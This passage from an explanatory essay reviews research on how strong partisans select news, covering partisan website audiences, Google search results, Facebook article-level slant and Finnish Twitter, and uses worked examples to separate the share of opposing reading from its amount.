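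Moving towards the other side isn't always an improvement. Among people with weaker partisan views, following pro-government outlets also reduced support for democratic principles. Whether an opposing source makes people better informed depends on its content, and a reader who resists a government's propaganda may be judging it correctly.

In the Turkish experiment, stronger partisans increased their use of opposing outlets less than weaker partisans did, and their opinions generally changed somewhat less, but they showed no sign of defiantly turning away. The researchers tentatively estimate that a given amount of opposing news persuaded both groups about equally. If that is right, strong partisans in Türkiye were harder to persuade mainly because they read less opposing news, not because they read it more unfairly.

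## What people with strong views read in everyday life

In most experiments on selective exposure, the researchers decide what participants can choose from. In everyday life, people also choose whether to read about politics at all, where to look and how long to spend reading.

Garrett's study of partisan news readers falls somewhere between a laboratory experiment and everyday reading. In early 2005, Garrett recruited readers of AlterNet, a left-wing news site, and WorldNetDaily, a right-wing one. Three-fifths of them called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national proportion. Each reader picked an issue, such as same-sex marriage, and saw the headline, source and a short excerpt of five recent Google News stories about it. They ticked any that interested them, rated how much they expected each story to support their view and how much to challenge it, and then had 15 minutes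 to read the ones they had ticked.

Participants rated support and challenge separately, so a story could score high on both. Each extra point of expected support, on a scale from 2 to 10, raised the odds of ticking a story by about 28 percent, while each extra point of expected challenge lowered them by about 6 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. For a reader with a 50 percent chance of ticking a story, four more points of support would raise that chance to 73 percent, and four more points of challenge would lower it to 44 percent.

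Participants expected slightly more challenge (7.05) than support (6.53) from the stories they ticked. They wanted their own side to be in the stories, but they weren't looking for stories free of opposing views. However, they gave these ratings after ticking the stories, so some may have adjusted their expectations to fit their choices.

Participants in Garrett's study also spent about 9 percent longer on a story for each extra point of challenge they found in it, compared with 2 percent for each point of support. This suggests that they kept reading when they met an opposing view, but not that they were open to persuasion. Taber and Lodge's students also spent longer on opposing arguments, and mostly used the time to argue against them. Garrett's analysis didn't adjust for story length, which may explain some of the extra time, since longer stories have more room for opposing views.

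These readers had already chosen a partisan site before Garrett showed them a mix of stories. The study therefore shows how strong partisans react to opposing views in the news, but not how often they encounter those views.

### Share and amount

Someone who reads a lot about politics can read many articles from opposing sources even if they make up a small share of her reading. The table shows an invented month of political reading for two people.

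| Reader | Own side | Neutral | Other side | Total pages | Other side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual reader | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Strong partisan | 240 | 120 | 40 | 400 | 10% |

In this comparison, the strong partisan reads twenty times as many pages as the casual reader, and the share of those pages that come from the other side is half as large. She therefore reads ten times as many opposing pages. A strong partisan reads fewer opposing pages than a casual reader only if the opposing share of her reading falls by a larger factor than her total reading rises.

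If her own side's outlets leave out an important fact, she may learn it from a single opposing page, so the number of opposing pages she reads matters. But if she judges which side is right by how much evidence she has seen for each, the balance between the two sides matters more. She has read 200 more pages from her own side than from the other, while the casual reader has read only two more. She may therefore know her opponents' arguments better than he does and also have a more lopsided impression of the evidence.

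### Readers of partisan websites

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, used 2009 data from comScore, a company that records the browsing of volunteers, to study the audiences of 119 American news and opinion sites. For each site, they calculated the percentage of visitors who were conservative, leaving out those who called themselves middle of the road. A person's "conservative exposure" is the average of these percentages across the sites she visits. The isolation index is

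$$I = E_C - E_L$$

where E_C is the average exposure of conservatives and E_L is the average exposure of liberals. It would be 100 percentage points if the two groups never visited the same sites, and zero if their reading didn't differ at all.

The index for online news was 7.5, the difference between conservatives' average exposure of 60.6 percent and liberals' 53.1 percent. This was higher than the index for broadcast television news (1.8) but lower than for national newspapers (10.4). It was also far lower than the index for the people Americans said they trusted (30.3), so the people they trusted were much more politically alike than the audiences of the sites they read.

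People could have preferred agreement and still shown low isolation, because more than half of all visits went to four large sites with politically mixed audiences: Yahoo News, AOL News, msnbc.com and cnn.com. Most experiments don't offer a neutral option like these.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that people with strong views and people with milder views visited sites with similar shares of the other side in their audiences. When very conservative people visited a site, an average of 23 percent of its audience was liberal, compared with 26 percent for somewhat conservative people and 27 percent for all users. When very liberal people visited a site, an average of 34 percent of its audience was conservative, the same as for somewhat liberal people and compared with 38 percent for all users. These percentages count middle-of-the-road visitors as part of the audience.

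Visitors to the most partisan sites were unusually likely to visit the other side's sites. The table shows the percentage of each group who visited the *New York Times* and Fox News websites in the same month.

| Visitors to | Visited nytimes.com | Visited foxnews.com |
|---|---|---|
| Any website | 6% | 5% |
| Yahoo News | 12% | 9% |
| rushlimbaugh.com (conservative radio host) | 31% | 49% |
| glennbeck.com (conservative broadcaster) | 21% | 44% |
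| thinkprogress.org (liberal blog) | 48% | 33% |
| moveon.org (liberal campaign group) | 27% | 12% |

Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that people who visit strongly partisan sites are very interested in politics and read more news of every kind. People who get all their news from one source tend to read little, and that source is usually a large centrist site.

However, someone who visited nytimes.com once in a month counts the same as someone who read it every day. The isolation index rises as it accounts more fully for how much people read. Weighting each person equally, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate an index of 3.2 when repeated visits to a site count once a month, 5.3 when they count once a day, 9.1 for page views and 10.8 for minutes. People seem to have visited a fairly wide range of sites but spent most of their time on those that suited them.

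The index also rises from 5.3 to 7.5 if every daily visit counts equally instead of every person. This implies that people who visited more news sites read a more one-sided mix of news, like the strong partisan in the invented example.

Some visits to opposing sites may have been hostile. A ThinkProgress reader could have reached Fox News through a link in a post mocking it, and a few visitors to Rush Limbaugh's site were probably opponents who wanted to know what he was saying. Other visits may have had nothing to do with politics, such as those to the *New York Times* for its restaurant reviews.

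In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Guess (2021) studied browsing in 2015 and 2016 and found that most Americans had fairly moderate media diets, whatever their politics. The left-right distributions of Democrats' and Republicans' diets overlapped by nearly 65 percent in 2015 and about 50 percent in 2016, where 100 percent would mean they were identical. The exception was a small group of partisans who accounted for a disproportionate amount of the traffic to slanted sites. According to Nieman Lab's *Republicans and Democrats read a lot of the same news* (2020), Guess also found that most people don't read much about politics.

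When a few strong partisans read far more than everyone else, the same population can look moderate if researchers count people and partisan if they count pages. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people read like the casual reader in the example and five read like the strong partisan. The typical person then reads a balanced mix of sources, but the five partisans account for 2,000 of the 3,900 pages and about a third of the visits to opposing pages (200 of 580). An outlet that looked only at its visitors from the other side would find a much larger share of strong partisans among them than in the population.

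These studies suggest that the strongest partisans devote a somewhat smaller share of their reading to the other side, but still read more opposing material than most people do because they read so much more about politics. The evidence about amount is weaker than the evidence about share, because Gentzkow and Shapiro's figures for cross-visiting describe the readers of certain sites, not people who said they had strong views. A direct test would count how many opposing pages strong partisans, weak partisans and independents each read in the same month.

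### What Google shows and what people click

Most browsing records include only the pages people opened. If someone never opened an opposing article, she may have ignored a hundred of them or never seen one. To find out which, researchers also need to record what was on the screen.

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to save the Google results volunteers saw around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. They scored each news outlet from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows how much further right the average score was for strong Republicans than for strong Democrats.

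| News outlets | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| In the results people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| In all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Even the largest gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats, 0.206, is only about half the difference between MSNBC (−0.62) and *The Washington Post* (−0.23), two outlets that Democrats shared more than Republicans did. But the gap was wider where people had more control over what they saw. Google showed the two groups similar outlets, and the small differences came partly from their search terms. The groups differed more in which results they clicked, and most in their overall browsing, which included sites they visited without searching.

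Strong Republicans clicked on outlets further to the right than independents did, even after Robertson and colleagues adjusted for participants' searches. Strong Democrats' clicks did not clearly differ from those of independents. In their overall browsing, both groups visited more news from their own side than independents did, and the pattern was less consistent among weaker partisans. This agrees with the web-tracking evidence that people with strong views have more one-sided news diets, though not by a large margin.

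These average scores can't show how much anyone read from the other side. Someone who reads only a centrist newspaper can have the same score as someone who reads equal amounts from the far left and the far right, but only the second person regularly reads views she strongly opposes. The score also doesn't depend on how many articles someone read.

Search engines may bring people to outlets they wouldn't otherwise visit. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared people who reached news sites through Google with those who reached them in other ways. The visitors from Google were more politically mixed, with an average variance of 3.59 on a left-right scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.92 for the others. People who search for a news event may click on whichever outlet answers their question, instead of choosing the outlet first as they do when they type in a web address.

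### Articles, feeds and friends

All of these browsing studies classify an article by the outlet that published it. A Democrat and a Republican who both read the *New York Times* therefore count as having read the same thing, even if the Democrat reads its left-wing columnists and the Republican reads its conservative ones.

In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured the slant of individual articles rather than whole outlets. They trained a language model on about 3,000 articles that experts had rated from very left-wing to very right-wing, then used it to rate about a million political articles that some 100 American outlets published in 2019. About 70 percent of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet rather than between outlets.

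Braghieri and colleagues combined these ratings with Facebook's records of users' clicks. The average article Republicans read on Facebook was further right than the average article Democrats read, and the gap was 89 percent as large as the one between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. When the researchers instead gave every article its outlet's average slant, as the older studies do, the gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank by about a third. Outlet-level studies can therefore seriously underestimate how much partisans' reading differs.

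The gap was larger among people with a clear political identity on Facebook. Facebook classifies users as liberal or conservative from the political pages they like, and Braghieri and colleagues think most users with these labels are strong partisans. The gap between the two groups was about one and a half times the distance between the *New York Times* and Fox News. This is much larger than the gap in the browsing studies, which suggests that people with strong views can get quite one-sided news on social media even if they visit a wide range of outlets.

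The underestimate seems to matter mainly for social media. Braghieri and colleagues also tracked a separate panel's browsing from page to page. Democrats and Republicans who went straight to outlets' homepages chose different outlets, but within each outlet they read articles with almost the same slant. When they started from social media, they also read differently slanted articles from the same outlet. So a conservative who typed in the *New York Times*'s address probably read much the same mix of articles as its liberal readers, but one who arrived through Facebook may have come to read a conservative columnist.

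Even that mixture contains less opposing content than the outlets' reputations suggest. In both the *New York Times* and Fox News, at least half of the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's usual side. People who visit an opposing outlet therefore often read an article that doesn't favor the other side, so counts of these visits overstate how much of the other side's case people read.

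The articles that appeared in partisans' Facebook feeds accounted for 83 percent of the gap between what the two sides read. In Robertson and colleagues' study, the gap in what Google showed partisans was 58 percent as large as the gap in what they clicked in 2018, and 39 percent as large in 2020. The two studies measure slant differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but more of the gap was evidently present before people clicked on Facebook than on Google.

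Facebook's users also had a part in this. A person's feed depends on which pages she follows and who her friends are, as well as on the ranking algorithm, which may have learned from her earlier clicks. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that if feeds had reflected only what people's friends shared, the gap in what people saw would still have been at least 60 percent of its actual size, because friends tend to have similar politics and to share articles they agree with. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025), which matched American voters to their Twitter accounts, likewise reports that users tend to form politically similar networks.

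People rarely choose friends to control the news they see. A woman who follows her cousins and former classmates may get a one-sided feed because of where she grew up, which is de facto exposure rather than a preference for agreement. But if she has muted the one cousin who votes differently, part of her feed reflects avoidance. A record of her clicks would look the same in both cases, and it would miss the muting because she did it once, perhaps years ago.

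Seeing a lot of both sides is harder on television than on the web. A keen reader can open an opposing page in a few seconds, but a television viewer has to give up an hour of one channel to watch an hour of another. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, point out that studies of web browsing leave out the larger television audience. The Fox News viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment aren't typical, but their habits beforehand show that someone can follow politics for many hours a week and still see very little of the other side's news.

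### Other countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where two parties dominate politics and many outlets have an obvious political leaning. The Debrief's *Americans Are More Likely to Choose News That Supports Their Beliefs* describes a study by Tetsuro Kobayashi, Ling Liu and Zhifan Zhang that compared Americans with people in Japan and Hong Kong. Participants browsed mock news sites with political and non-political headlines, while the researchers recorded which articles they opened and how long they kept them open. Americans preferred articles that agreed with them, and this pattern was much less common in Japan and Hong Kong.

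Kobayashi attributes the difference to America's emotionally divided politics and partisan outlets. The results fit this explanation, since people who are used to neutral news may not think of an article as belonging to a side. But the three places differ in many other ways, including how their elections work and how freely their journalists can report, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. The comparison does show that researchers shouldn't assume an American figure for selective exposure applies elsewhere.

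Partisans can also use different news in a country like Finland, where mainstream outlets are generally neutral and widely trusted. Malkamäki and Gronow (2026), in *Audience Capture, Selective Exposure, Affective Assimilation or Ideological Sorting?*, studied 107,005 posts on Finnish Twitter between 2015 and 2023 that linked to news articles about climate change. They used retweet patterns to sort users into a liberal left, a moderate right and a conservative right, the last of which included supporters of the populist Finns Party.

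The groups differed most in the type of outlet they posted articles from. In a typical three-month period, about 77 percent of active liberal-left users posted at least one article from a mainstream outlet, compared with 46 percent of conservative-right users. For tabloids, the figures were about 15 percent and 39 percent. Conservative-right users may post tabloid articles because they like the style or subject matter, rather than because they prefer sources they agree with.

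Malkamäki and Gronow checked whether members of different groups posted the same articles from the same outlet, to separate the choice of article from the choice of outlet. Their index is negative if two groups mostly post the same articles and positive if each mostly posts its own. Between the liberal left and the conservative right, the two groups furthest apart politically, it rose from about −0.21 in 2015 to 0.16 in late 2022, although the 2015 figure is uncertain. These two groups still had many articles in common. For the other two pairs of groups, the index stayed mostly below zero.

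Because posting is public, it may exaggerate differences in what people read, as likes and shares did in Barrie and colleagues' experiment. A Finnish user may have read ten articles on a climate proposal and posted only the one her followers would enjoy, or she may have posted an article to criticize it. Only 11 percent of the posts contained a comment that the researchers' software classed as positive or negative, so it is usually impossible to tell whether someone was recommending an article or attacking it.
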